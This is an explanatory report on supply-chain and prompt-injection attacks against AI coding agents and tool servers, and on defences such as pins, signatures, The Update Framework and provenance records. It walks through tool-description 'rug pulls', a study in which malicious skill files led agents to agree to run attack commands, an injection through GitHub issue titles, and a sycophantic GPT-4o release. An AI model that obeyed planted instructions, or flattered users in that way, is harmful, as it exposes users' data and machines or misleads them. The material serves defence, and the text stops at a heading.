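When an agent connects to a tool server, it requests a list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the agent passes this text to the model. The user may approve a tool at this point. The next time the agent connects, the server can send a different description. If the agent doesn't compare it with the approved one, it won't ask the user to approve the tool again.

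In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published what seems to be the first demonstration of this, and called it a "rug pull". It worked as follows:

1. The user connected an agent to a genuine tool server for WhatsApp and to a second server, controlled by the attacker, that offered a random fact of the day.
2. The user approved the fact tool, which had a harmless description.
3. The next time the agent started, the attacker's server sent a new description with hidden instructions about how to use WhatsApp.
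4. When the user later asked the agent to send a message, it sent their chat history to the attacker's number.

The attacker's server had no access to WhatsApp and only had to influence an agent that had it. Changing the description did not require a new version of the agent, the WhatsApp server or any plugin.

A provider can prevent unreviewed changes to descriptions from taking effect by keeping a copy of the versions it reviewed. In the forum post *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez complained that a small change to a published description wasn't showing up in ChatGPT. Someone replied that ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot, so the developer would have to submit the new text for approval.

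OpenAI's rules may have loosened since then. Its submission instructions now say that ChatGPT picks up changes to a plugin's tool server automatically, and that eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. They also say that changes to skills require a new upload. OpenAI may still require a full review for ineligible server changes.

A tool's results can still change after its description is frozen. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks the list of tools but sends each request to the developer's live server. A weather tool could return only a forecast on Monday, then add hidden instructions on Tuesday, which the model would also read.

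Companies can give Codex a list of approved tool servers, and Codex disables any server whose name or identity doesn't match, according to OpenAI. This stops an employee from adding an unknown server, but it does much less to protect against an approved server whose operator sells it, loses control of it or starts sending different text.

### An experiment with 2,826 malicious skills

If a bad skill does reach an agent, the model might still recognise the danger and refuse. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested how often this happens with two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The experiment had four steps:

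1. The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of attack techniques for testing defences.
2. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files.
3. Each file told the agent to run the command as a mandatory "preflight" step before starting any other work.
4. The researchers put the file in a project folder and asked the agent to build a simple web app.

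Both agents had 120 seconds and could act without human approval. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the command or clearly stated that it would.

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Successful attacks | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Successful attacks, for commands that steal data | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Runs in which the agent recognised the attack and refused | 17 | 95 |

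Which model had written the description made little difference. The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 112 of the 5,629 runs, or about 2%. In most other failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the preflight step or mentioned it and went on with the web app. Qwen Code also skipped the step 74 times because it seemed irrelevant to the task, which protects the user even though the agent hasn't noticed any danger.

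The success rates depend on how the researchers interpreted the agents' words. They used three small language models as judges and took the majority verdict, then also counted some clear promises to run the command that the majority had missed. For Qwen Code, the judges' individual estimates ranged from 22.4% to 94.8%. One researcher checked a sample by hand, mostly runs on which the judges disagreed, which gave an estimate of 70.9%. This check makes the overall figure for Qwen Code more believable than the judges' disagreement suggests, but the figure depends heavily on one person's reading.

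A bigger limitation is that the researchers confirmed in only one of the 5,629 runs that the agent had executed the malicious command. Yang and colleagues think the time limit and restricted test environment cut agents off after they had agreed to run it. But they also report that in preliminary tests, 120 seconds was enough for both agents to reach the point of running or declining the command. So the 96% for Gemini CLI measures how often it agreed to a malicious step, and the rate of successful break-ins is unknown.

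Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, since attackers could use more elaborate disguises. That may be right, but parts of the setup probably raised the rates. The request for a web app included instructions to look for available skills and to "execute necessary steps non-interactively", so running a mandatory setup step was close to what the user had asked for. The experiment also used only one task and one style of disguise, and did not include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

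All 2,826 skills were malicious from the start, and none was an update. But an update could put the same text into a skill that the user already trusts, and these two agents would rarely have objected. Yang and colleagues suggest scanning each skill before the agent loads it, with a language model checking whether the description matches what the commands do. They didn't measure how well this would work.

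### Changes on the provider's side

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday evening to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's behaviour therefore changed several times in less than a week without users having to install anything.

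Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Nobody intended any harm but, as with store review, the checks missed the problem because they measured other qualities.

A system prompt change can be even smaller and faster. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the change was unauthorised and bypassed its prompt review process. Under the terms used for extensions, this was a hijack, apparently by someone who already had access inside the company.

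xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, but they can't easily confirm that the published text is the one the model receives.

Both cases involved chatbots, so the damage was mostly bad answers. If a coding agent used the same model or prompt, the change could also affect which files it edits and which commands it runs. Developers who pay for direct access to a model can often choose a dated version, which protects them from an unexpected replacement until the provider retires that version. ChatGPT users normally get whatever version OpenAI is running that day.

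### How much sandboxes and approval prompts help

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI's *Codex* describes a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces, with network access off by default. In the sample configuration, the sandbox is also read-only by default. If the sandbox works with these settings, an agent could not delete a project or upload a password file from the command line, even if it followed a malicious skill's instruction to do so.

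Codex has some protection against plugin updates too. Plugins can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Codex ignores a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted their current definitions. But a definition may be a single line that runs a script stored elsewhere in the plugin. If the user's trust covers only that line, an update could replace the script without triggering another review.

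The protection weakens as people give the agent more to do. A coding agent in read-only mode can't write code, so many users will allow it to change files in the project. A malicious skill could then add a few lines to the project, and the developer might later run them outside the sandbox. Codex's network restrictions don't cover web search, connected apps or tool servers, which have separate controls. Claude Code's own sandbox isn't available when the agent runs directly on Windows.

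In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Vaughan (2026) argues that Codex's sandbox would block many of the commands in Yang and colleagues' experiment. He also points out that the sandbox applies to the whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins get the same permissions. Someone who allows network access for one plugin may be allowing it for all of them.

Approval prompts are probably weaker than sandboxes, because they rely on someone noticing a problem. In Codex's default mode, the model determines when an approval prompt appears, and malicious text may influence this. Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious Claude Code plugin bypassed the approval prompt and sent out the user's files. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, the user had to approve the outgoing message, but the attacker had put so many spaces before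 the stolen chats that the user would have had to scroll sideways to see them.

A malicious version of the agent program could leave out the agent's own sandbox and prompts, so the limits have to come from outside the program, for example from a separate virtual machine. Even inside a virtual machine, a malicious update can read and send email if the user has connected a mailbox to the agent.

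## Malicious releases of agent software, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, people had used the update channels of AI agents to attack the agents' users. Enough is known about four cases up to late 2026 to compare them. They involve Amazon's coding assistant, a tool server for sending email, the coding agent Cline, and altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in a marketplace run by Cursor.

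### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant, and its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) had nearly a million installs in July 2025. Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a token in the system that builds the extension had more permissions than it needed, and someone used it to add their own code to the repository. Amazon's release process then included that code in version 1.84.0, which came out on 17 July.

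So the attacker never had to log in to the extension store. Amazon published the malicious version itself, without noticing what was in it.

The added code contained a written instruction telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. After security researchers alerted Amazon, it cancelled the token, removed the code and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The malicious version was current for about a week at most.

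Amazon said that a syntax error had kept the instruction from running and that no customer resources were affected. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Both had an interest in their own explanation, but both said the code didn't work. Amazon didn't publish how many of the nearly one million installations received version 1.84.0.

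### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated emails, such as receipts and password resets. In 2025 an independent developer published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, the JavaScript registry, so that agents could send email through a Postmark account. The developer had copied it from code that Postmark had published on GitHub under the same name. Users could easily have mistaken it for an official product, but Postmark said it had nothing to do with the npm package.

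The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. There is no sign that anyone stole the publisher account or bought the package. The developer apparently used their own release rights, though it is not publicly known whether they planned this from the start.

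Koi, the security company that later described ShadyPanda, noticed the change in behaviour and published its findings about a week after the release. The developer then deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already in use kept forwarding email until users removed them.

Koi, which sells protection against this kind of add-on, estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week and that roughly 300 organisations were using it. The second figure is based on a guess that one download in five led to active use. Only the developer knows how many emails arrived.

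An approval prompt would not have revealed the hidden recipient, because the server added it after the agent had handed over the message. A sandbox that blocked the server's network access would have stopped the copying, but it would also have stopped the server from sending email.

### Cline 2.3.0, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program installed from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program, according to a copy of the advisory in OSV, a public database of software flaws (*Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script*, 2026).

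The attacker changed only one file from the previous legitimate release of Cline, adding an instruction to install a second AI agent, OpenClaw, whenever someone installed Cline. OpenClaw is a genuine open-source program that many people choose to use, but the people who installed this release hadn't asked for it.

Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later. It also cancelled the stolen token. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to check for it and uninstall it separately. The editor extensions were unaffected. Cline's advisory doesn't identify who first noticed the malicious release.

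The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads during the eight hours, according to The Hacker News. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The downloads probably came from fewer than 4,000 people, because npm also counts downloads by automated systems, such as test servers that install everything afresh on each run.

Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation did not start the background service that OpenClaw needs in order to act. The release could, however, have run any command on the affected computers.

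The method of entry is the more worrying part of this case because it involved another AI agent. Cline had set up Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read and respond to new bug reports in its GitHub repository. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that Claude had far more access than this job required. Anyone with a GitHub account could put instructions in the title of a bug report, and those instructions could eventually expose the secrets that Cline used for publishing.

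Cline had introduced the flaw on 21 December 2025, about eight weeks before the attack. The Hacker News reported that the attacker used the weakness Khan had described, but that the attacker's identity and aims were unclear. Khan had found that the credentials for Cline's nightly test builds carried the same publishing rights as those for its normal releases. If the test credentials had worked only for test builds, an attacker who stole them could have reached only users who had chosen to try unfinished versions.

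### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026

Cursor's editor gets its extensions from Cursor's own marketplace. On 29 October 2026, from about 02:27 to 13:35 Pacific time, the marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which lets people use the coding agent inside the editor.

Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, named only version 2.1.313 and stated that at most 5,000 users were affected. Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* also listed version 2.1.312 and clarified that 5,000 was the maximum number of users who could have received a malicious copy, based on how many requested those versions that day. Cursor hasn't published how many computers ran the code.

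The altered copies contained the whole genuine extension with extra code in front. Hall (2026) found in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that this code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had done anything with it. The code tried to install a backdoor using SSH, a standard way of logging in to a computer remotely. It also sent the attacker details about the computer and its user, including the username, the public internet address and the names of environment variables.

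Hall works for Phorion, which sells protection for computers and says it discovered the backdoor. Cursor wrote that it removed the extension as soon as it detected the problem, and did not credit anyone with the discovery. It then shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys, and got the hosting provider to take the attacker's server offline.

### What Cursor and Anthropic said about the way in

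An early report, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), said that Anthropic's official extension had been compromised and that the malicious copy it analysed came from Open VSX, a public registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors. If both claims had been right, the attacker would probably have had Anthropic's publishing rights, and users of several other editors would also have been at risk.

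Anthropic's staff denied this. Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, cites an Anthropic engineer who said publicly that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish the altered copy. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) cites a post in which an Anthropic staff member said that the versions in the company's official channels were fine and that only Cursor's users were affected.

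Cursor agreed from the first day that Anthropic had not made the malicious version, but it didn't explain how the attacker had got in until 13 November. By its account, the attack went through these stages:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The key opened a store of records of coding agents' past sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number of these records still contained credentials that should have been removed.
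3. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used. There they found old source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. With one of the stolen credentials, the attacker put altered copies of the extension directly into the marketplace's cache, the store of ready-made copies that it sends to users.

This settles the main dispute in Anthropic's favour. Cursor also says that Open VSX never had the malware, which contradicts OpenSourceMalware's early report. The mistake is understandable, since Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX and copies from the two look much alike.

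Cursor hasn't explained why someone could use a credential found in its internal data to change files that thousands of editors would download and run. The order of events is also unclear. In its account, Cursor first describes its monitoring systems detecting the intruder, and then describes the malicious extension. If the events happened in that order, Cursor already knew that someone was inside its systems when the extension appeared, and was still finding and closing off their access.

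The second stage involves a problem specific to agents. A coding agent's session record can contain anything the agent read or typed, including passwords, and companies keep these records to train models. Cursor reported that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed in this way, but that was enough for the attacker to gain further access.

### Why clean copies elsewhere did not protect Cursor's users

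Heaton reports that Microsoft checked its own VS Code marketplace and npm and did not find the malicious versions. Open VSX did not have them either. Someone who looked up the extension in any of these places on 29 October would have found a genuine product from its publisher.

Cursor's editor instead downloads from Cursor's marketplace, which sends the copy in its cache. The attacker changed that copy after Anthropic had published the file and Open VSX had passed it on, so nothing Anthropic did to protect its publisher account could have prevented the attack.

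The version number did not reveal the backdoor either. Two developers could apparently both have had version 2.1.313 on that day, one clean and one with the backdoor, depending on which editor they used. Telling them apart would have required comparing the files. If Cursor's marketplace or editor had automatically compared each cached copy with the original on Open VSX, it would have detected the altered ones immediately.

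This is also why the case differs somewhat from the hijack of Cyberhaven's extension, in which the attacker used the publisher's own rights to release a new version. Here the attacker took over part of the store, while Anthropic kept full control of its release rights. A store's cache can hold extensions from thousands of publishers. Cursor checked all the other extensions and found that none had been altered.

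### Why the backdoor mostly failed

The attacker could log in to a victim's computer only if its SSH service was running, and on most personal computers it is off. The malicious code tried to turn it on but usually failed. Hall found mistakes in the code for both Mac and Windows. On a Mac, the code treated an error message as a sign that there was nothing to turn on. On Windows, it relied on a program that Windows doesn't normally have.

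The second reason, according to Cursor, is that turning on the service requires administrator rights, which an extension doesn't have on most computers. Even flawless code would therefore have failed at this point on many machines, because of an ordinary operating system protection unrelated to AI agents or marketplaces.

Cursor's first notice is a little too reassuring. It says the attacker could not have logged in where the code failed to turn on remote login. Hall points out that some people already have remote login switched on, so the backdoor could have worked on their computers anyway. Developers are more likely than most people to have it on. Users who did were protected because Cursor had the attacker's server taken down.

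The code also added the attacker's key to the computer's list of trusted logins and installed scripts that tried to reconnect about once a minute. The scripts kept running after the user uninstalled the extension. Cursor published clean-up scripts and recommended changing any passwords that an affected computer could reach.

Heaton proposes a release delay, but a delay of exactly 11 hours would have ended about eight minutes before Cursor removed the extension.

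### AIR's count of 925 hijacked skills

AIR, a company that sells scanning and a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons, reports a much larger number. Its *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 article about a way to bypass plugin pinning, refers to the company's earlier SkillJacking research. By AIR's count, that research covered 925 hijacked skills and 134,000 affected agents.

AIR describes the method only as taking over the repositories behind the skills. That could mean stealing a maintainer's login, or registering an account name the maintainer had given up, which would make old links lead to the new owner.

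It is also unclear who hijacked the 925 skills. AIR introduces the number with "we showed", and its researchers had earlier built a malicious skill themselves and gained control of over 26,000 agents. The 925 may therefore be skills that AIR's own researchers took over, or could have taken over, as a demonstration. If so, they are evidence of a serious weakness but not of 925 crimes. AIR's summary mentions no stolen data or damage.

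The 134,000 agents average about 145 per skill. AIR doesn't say in the summary whether an agent is a person, an installation or a download, and a download count would include people who tried a skill only once. Until this is clear, the figure shouldn't be added to the numbers for the other four cases.

### The four cases compared

| | Amazon Q 1.84.0 | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Cline 2.3.0 | Claude Code 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, from Cursor |
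|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
| Source of release rights | Build token with too much power | Publisher's own | Stolen publishing token | Stolen credential for the marketplace's cache |
| What the release did | Told the agent to delete files and cloud resources | Copied outgoing emails | Installed OpenClaw | Tried to install a backdoor; sent computer details |
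| Time available | About a week at most | About a week | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Possible reach | Unknown; nearly 1 million installs in total | About 300 organisations, on a rough estimate | About 4,000 downloads | At most 5,000 users |
| Who noticed | Outside researchers | Koi | Not stated | Phorion, by its own account |
| Main limit on the harm | Code that didn't run | Few users | Harmless choice of program | Errors in the code; lack of administrator rights |

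The row on reach uses four different units, so the cases can't be ranked by size. Amazon's figure is by far the largest but also the least informative.

### Whether agent attacks are mostly hijacks

None of the four releases is known to have followed a sale. Three involved unauthorized access, but only the Amazon and Cline cases were hijacks in the strict sense, in which an attacker uses the publisher's own release rights. In the fourth, the publisher itself turned against its users.

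Four cases are too few to show that purchases are a problem for browser extensions but not for agents. If a quarter of all malicious agent releases came from purchases, and each reported case were an independent draw from the total, there would be about a 32% chance that none of the four came from a purchase. If the share were half, the chance would be about 6%.

The reported cases are not a random sample, either. Amazon and Anthropic are famous, and many researchers watch their products. A skill that a hobbyist sold to a stranger would attract much less attention. Sales can also take longer to discover, as with The Great Suspender. And because agent add-ons are new (MCP dates only from November 2024), developers of popular tool servers have had less time to get tired of them and look for a buyer.

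Stolen access appears to have caused most of the known cases, while the share caused by purchases is still unknown. Including AIR's 925 skills would greatly increase the number of hijacks, but they can't be counted as hijacks until it is clear who took them over.

### Whether attackers' errors kept losses small

Nobody has reported large losses from any of the four releases. The attackers' mistakes best explain this for Amazon Q, unless the code was defective on purpose. They are also part of the explanation for the Claude Code extension, along with the operating system's limits, the short exposure window and the removal of the attacker's server.

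The other two cases don't fit this pattern. Cline's attacker made no obvious error, but installed a legitimate program and didn't start it. That may have been a joke, a demonstration or an unfinished plan. The postmark-mcp code worked as its author intended, and losses were limited mainly because few people used the server. Even those losses may not be small, since one copied password-reset email can be enough to take over an account.

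No check stopped any of the four releases before users could get them. Amazon's release process, npm and Cursor's marketplace each distributed a version that the legitimate publisher had not intended or that users would have refused. Defenders reduced the harm only after the releases were available, and the two fastest responses took 8 and 11 hours.

Those hours would have been long enough for a more capable attacker to do harm. The malicious Claude Code extension collected the names of environment variables but not their contents, which can include passwords. Reading those contents would not have required administrator rights or a working backdoor. In the Trust Wallet case, the malicious release was available for about a day, and the attacker took roughly $8.5 million.

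## What signatures, pins and provenance records prove

Software distributors can run several checks, including comparing files, which would have exposed the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. These checks can prove, for example, that two files are identical or that a certain key was used to sign a release, but none of them proves that a program is safe to run.

### Hashes and pins

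A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are the same. Hashes therefore provide integrity, meaning that the code running is exactly the code someone approved.

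A pin usually identifies the exact version by its hash. If a company records the hash of a plugin it has reviewed, its installer can reject any download whose hash doesn't match. This works even if an attacker runs the download server, as long as the company got the hash from somewhere else. A hash printed beside the download link is much less useful, because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

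Version numbers and tags are weaker pins because someone can attach the same label to different code. Red Hat advises plugin developers to direct users to tagged releases and to protect the tags so that an attacker can't move an existing one to malicious code.

The timing of the check also matters. Codex doesn't recheck skill files between sessions, according to Vaughan, so it wouldn't notice if a skill changed after installation. He cites SkillHarm, a June 2026 study in which attacks using skills that later altered themselves succeeded 69.3% of the time. Vaughan recommends recording each skill's hash at installation and comparing it every time the agent loads the skill.

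### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

In September 2026, AIR, the company that counted 925 hijacked skills, disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell. Four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that they had received it.

The plugins were in Git, the system most developers use to store successive versions of their code. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash. It also lets developers name branches, and on some hosting sites a branch name can look exactly like a commit hash. According to AIR, the attack on three of the agents worked like this:

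1. A marketplace reviewed a plugin and pinned it to a commit.
2. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository created a branch whose name was the same 40 characters, put malicious code in it and made it the default branch.
3. The agent asked Git for those 40 characters, and Git chose the branch over the commit.
4. The agent installed the malicious code and reported that it had installed the pinned version.

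Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem. It fetched the right commit, but then used a temporary label, FETCH_HEAD, to select the code. If the repository's default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, Gemini CLI selected the code from that branch instead of the fetched commit.

The agents used the hash to look up the software but didn't check that what arrived matched it. For the pin to be useful, an installer has to compute the hash of what it received and stop if the two differ. AIR's proposed fix is one line of code that does this.

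The table combines AIR's account with the public release notes as they stood on 27 September 2026.

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August, and OpenAI's change list includes it |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The change list shows no such check |
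| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the program |

Despite AIR's findings, GitHub's documentation said that branch changes could not affect a pinned Copilot plugin. The Hacker News reported that none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September. A company that relies on advisories or release notes to decide when to update could easily have missed the Claude Code fix.

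The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline describes how many people use these agents, but an attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block the version of the attack that uses hash-shaped branch names by accepting only hosts that reject such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins already on GitHub were probably safe from that version, but restricting hosts would not have helped Gemini CLI. AIR says its own marketplace was unaffected.

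Even so, the flaw undermined pinning when people need it most. A pin is supposed to protect users if a plugin's owner turns against them, loses the account or sells the repository, and an attacker would get the control this attack needs in those same ways.

### What a signature adds

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. It doesn't show that the person was entitled to have the key or had read the code.

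What a signature proves depends on who holds the signing key. By default, the Chrome store holds it, so the signature shows only that a package came through the store. Microsoft describes a plugin marketplace design in which each plugin carries its own signature, and the installer checks it against a list of trusted keys before writing anything to disk. Apache Magpie, which provides skills for coding agents, offers its marketplace entries as a convenience derived from its signed source release. Users who don't want to rely on a marketplace can install from that release instead.

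A signature also doesn't expire unless someone designs it to. If version 8 of a program has a serious flaw, its signature is still valid after version 9 fixes it, so an attacker can offer people the old version. And if the publisher has only one key, whoever steals it can sign anything.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, a public specification for software update systems, deals with both problems. Work on it began in 2009 and built on Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel's discovery of security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

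The framework divides the power to release software among four roles, each with its own keys. A role can have several keys, and its signature threshold is the number of keys that must sign. The last column of the table shows what a thief could do with enough keys to meet one role's threshold.

| Role | What it signs | Where to keep its keys | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | Offline | Replace the other roles' keys and take over the system |
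| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files users may install | Offline | Approve a malicious file, which the snapshot and timestamp roles must also list |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | Offer an inconsistent mix of lists, with help from the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online | Hide new updates until the snapshot expires |

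The timestamp key in The Update Framework has to be online because an automated system uses it to sign a fresh statement at regular intervals. This makes it the easiest key to steal, so the framework gives it very little power. The framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as a reason for keeping the timestamp and snapshot files separate.

The targets role can also delegate part of its power. For example, a marketplace could let a developer's keys approve only the files of that developer's plugin. Someone who stole those keys couldn't release anyone else's plugin, and the marketplace could cancel the delegation by signing a new list.

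When a program looks for updates, it works through the roles in order:

1. It fetches any newer root file, to learn which keys to trust.
2. It downloads the small timestamp file, checks its signatures and expiry date, and learns which snapshot is current.
3. It downloads the snapshot and learns which targets list is current.
4. It downloads that list and finds the hash and size of the file it wants.
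5. It downloads the file and checks that both match.

### How version numbers and expiry dates stop replays

In a replay attack, an attacker sends an old release that the publisher really did sign. For example, someone who controls a download server but has no signing keys could try to exploit a flaw in version 8 of a program by sending users that version with its original signature.

If a user already has version 9, the attacker has to get their computer to install an older version. The old lists have valid signatures, but each list has its own version number, and the updater rejects any list older than one it has already accepted.

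If the user still has version 8, the attacker can keep sending the old lists so that version 9 never appears. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. Expiry dates limit how long it can go unnoticed. If the timestamp file is valid for one day, the updater will detect within about a day that it has received nothing current. It still can't get version 9 from that server, and the framework lets the software's developers decide whether to warn the user, try another server or stop working.

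An attacker who has stolen signing keys can also give the lists an enormously high version number, so that the updater treats every later genuine list as old. To recover, the publisher replaces the snapshot or timestamp keys, and the updater then discards the version numbers it had stored for those roles.

### A 2-of-3 example

Suppose a plugin's targets role has three keys, held by Ana, Ben and Chloe on separate devices, and its threshold is two.

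If a thief steals Ana's key and signs a list that includes a malicious version, the updater rejects the list because it has only one of the two valid signatures required. Signing twice with Ana's key makes no difference, because the updater counts each key only once. Ben and Chloe can still sign an urgent security fix, so the theft doesn't stop legitimate updates.

The root key holders then sign a new root file that replaces Ana's key. Once an updater has this file, it ignores the stolen key. The other two keys still work, so users don't have to reinstall anything.

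Replacing a root key takes more care because no role ranks above root. The new root file needs signatures from enough of the old file's keys to meet the old threshold, and from enough of its own keys to meet the new one. If the old threshold was two and the new one is three, it needs signatures from at least two keys listed in the old file and three listed in the new one. A key listed in both counts toward both thresholds. A computer that has been off for years can catch up by downloading each root file in order.

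If each key has a chance *p* of being stolen in a given year, and thefts are independent, the chance that at least two of three keys are stolen is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For an invented *p* of 5%, that is about 0.7%, or one in 138, compared with one in 20 for a publisher with a single key. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to one in 8,000, but then losing one key would block every release.

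The thefts may not be independent. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all store their keys in the same company account, one break-in could expose all three, and the real risk would be much closer to 5%. Many extensions also have only one developer. That developer could keep three keys on three devices, but an attacker would still need to deceive or bribe only one person.

The framework offers little protection once attackers have stolen enough root keys to meet the signing threshold. Its specification advises assuming that they have already installed malware on users' computers, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

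### Where a build came from

A signature doesn't prove how a file was made. For most programs, automated build tools turn the source code into the package that users install. An attacker who controls those tools can add malicious code after reviewers have checked the source, and the publisher may then sign the package without noticing.

Provenance means verifiable records of who built a version, from what source and by what process. Several projects deal with different parts of this.

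- SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of requirements for build records. Its lowest build level requires only that a record exists. At the next level, a hosted build service signs it. The third level also requires isolated builds and a signing key that a project's own build scripts can't reach.
- in-toto covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that states who may carry out each step. Whoever does so signs a record of the files that went in and came out, and a checker confirms that the output of one step matches the input of the next.
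- Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys. It issues a certificate that links a signature to an identity, such as an email address or a build service, and that is valid only briefly. It records each signature in a public log.
- Trusted publishing does the same for upload tokens. The publisher tells a registry such as npm which repository and which automated workflow may release a package. At release time the workflow proves its identity and gets a token that soon stops working.

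Red Hat, where Sigstore began, recommends trusted publishing because it leaves no long-lived token to steal. An attacker used a stolen long-lived token to release Cline 2.3.0. However, an attacker who can change the workflow can make it request a new token, so Red Hat also advises requiring a second person to approve changes to workflow files.

A provenance record protects users only if the installer knows which source and workflow to expect and refuses any package without a matching record. Even then, a malicious release can have an accurate record. The malicious Amazon Q release, for example, would have had one, because it came from Amazon's own repository and release process.

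### The npm trusted publishing flaw

Trusted publishing also depends on how the registry identifies a repository. The company Bloom Security found that npm identified repositories by name instead of by their permanent ID (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

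If a developer gives up a GitHub account name, a stranger may be able to register it and create a repository at the old address. The stranger could then presumably use a workflow in that repository to release a new version of the developer's package without stealing any credentials. Anyone who checked only the repository's name in the provenance record would see the name they expected.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that someone could have hijacked, with over 10 million accumulated downloads between them, but neither number is a count of victims. Adebayo also reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of these packages. That shows agents try to install such packages, but a vulnerable package isn't necessarily malicious.

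Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Few people would check the provenance of that many packages by hand, so the installer would have to do it automatically.

### Public logs

A publisher, or someone who has taken over its server, could send a malicious version to one company and a clean version to everyone else, both with valid signatures. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that the operator can add to, and outsiders can tell if the operator removes an entry.

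The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. A user can confirm that a release is in the log without downloading all of it. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so about 30 are enough for a log with a billion entries.

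The log shows that everyone was offered the same version only if the updater refuses any release that isn't in the log and people in different places compare the log's final hash. Without that comparison, a dishonest operator could show different logs to different users.

With such a log, Cursor's editor would have rejected the altered Claude Code extension unless it was listed as a second file under the same version number. Anthropic could have set an alert for new entries under its name. But a log only makes a bad release visible, and somebody still has to check it. Cyberhaven took almost a day to notice that its extension had been hijacked, despite the Chrome store's release notices.

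### Reproducible builds

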